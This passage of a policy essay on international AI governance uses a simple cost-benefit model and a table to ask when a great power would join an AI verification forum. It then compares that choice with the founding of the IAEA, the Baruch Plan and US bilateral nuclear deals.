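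Verification lowers q, the chance that a rival cheats, because a rival that expects inspectors is less likely to cheat. It also tends to raise I, the loss from exposed secrets, because inspectors see sensitive information. If D, the loss from cheating, is 20 units, cutting q by 0.05 reduces the expected loss by one unit, so a check that achieves this is worthwhile only if it raises I by less than one unit. Adding members can raise I further if every member receives the details.

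| Forum | S | q | I | qD + I, with D = 20 | Does the power join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 10 | 0.5 | 3 | 13 | No |
| Observers see a sample of tests | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Inspectors see models and all logs | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 11 | No |
| Observers, with details sent to 100 states | 10 | 0.2 | 7 | 11 | No |
| Observers, but a bilateral channel already provides 6 units | 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 8 | No |

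The power stays out under the strictest inspection, even though that inspection makes cheating least likely. A forum with many members can avoid the problem in the fourth row by sending everyone a summary and restricting the details. More members can also raise S by reporting incidents that the others would have missed. If the hundred states in that row added two units of safety, the power would join, because there would be 12 units in favor of joining and 11 against.

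The last row shows why the US–China channel is appealing. S measures only the safety that the wider forum adds, so a bilateral deal that already provides most of the safety makes the forum less attractive, even if the forum itself stays the same.

Trump's remarks correspond to extreme values of D and S. If winning the race matters above all else, D might be 70, and q would have to be below 0.1. If the danger is a hoax, S is close to zero and no amount of verification helps. Supporters of a forum would need to offer better inspections to an official who fears Chinese cheating, and better evidence of danger to one who doesn't believe in it.

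A forum's requirements matter at least as much as its membership. A pause in training makes D large, since a cheating rival could take the lead. D is much smaller for incident reporting, because a power loses very little if its rival keeps quiet. With S = 4, D = 2 and I = 1, the power should join even if the rival is certain to cheat, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. This supports beginning with incident reports, as all four experts before the Security Council recommended.

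The inequality leaves out a lot. It includes the full safety benefit even when the rival cheats, which is too optimistic. If cheating destroys the benefit, the left side becomes S(1 − q), and with the original values the limit on q falls from 0.35 to about 0.23. But a power that discovers cheating can leave, so quick detection reduces D.

China also has to estimate the chance that the United States will break its word, and in June 2026 Washington imposed an export control on Anthropic's models and lifted it within three weeks. Each side's distrust gives the other a reason to prepare for failure, so q depends partly on how both behave. A single number for a whole country also leaves out domestic disagreement. VOA reported in November that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A government that shared her view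 would put S far higher than the present one does.

Finally, the inequality does not include the interests of people in other countries. A power's decision to stay out can be sensible by its own standards even if, without the forum, a hospital in a third country receives no warning.

### The agency that Washington founded

Great powers have sometimes accepted such bodies. The United States proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), paid for much of it and supplied its first director general, the congressman Sterling Cole. Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary in July 2026, argued that nuclear agreement came only after Hiroshima and that governments must not wait for an equivalent disaster before agreeing on AI, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026).

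Her summary omits the failure of the Baruch Plan, which shows that shock alone was not enough to produce an agreement. The United States presented the plan in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no state could have vetoed punishment for cheating. The Americans would have given up their bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government thought the other might use the interval to gain an advantage, and the plan failed.

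President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much weaker arrangement in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953. The nuclear powers would hand over some uranium to an international agency for electricity, medicine and farming in other countries. The statute of the resulting agency, the IAEA, came into force in July 1957.

Eisenhower hoped for peace, but he also expected an advantage. Two days after the speech, he wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The government also wanted to win over neutral countries and sell American reactors before competitors sold theirs. Secrecy had lost much of its value by then, since the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs.

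Above all, the agency hardly constrained the United States, its founder. It checked that other countries did not turn civil material into weapons, but it did not inspect the American weapons programme. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did not require the recognised nuclear powers to open all their plants to inspection. The United States later offered to open some of its own, but not those important to national security. The statute also reserves places on the IAEA's board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. In the model's terms, D and I were both small for Washington, and it could still expect real benefits.

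A frontier AI body under the Finnish–Norwegian plan would reverse this bargain. The models that most need checking are American, so the United States would mainly be inspected instead of sponsoring the inspections. Private companies own those models, whereas in 1953 the US government owned the uranium and could promise it to others.

Countries also lack an inducement to accept international inspections of AI. They accepted nuclear inspections partly because they wanted fuel and reactors, but Kratsios's export programme offers AI technology without an international body in between. The United States took a similar approach in the 1950s, when it signed dozens of bilateral nuclear agreements alongside the IAEA. At first its own inspectors checked how the buyers used the material, but from 1963, starting with Japan, it handed those inspections over to the agency.

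That precedent gives some hope that bilateral arrangements will one day contribute to a wider body, but it worked because the bilateral agreements already contained inspections that the IAEA could take over. In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios promised that buyers of American AI would get financing, training and control over their own data, but he did not mention safety inspections.
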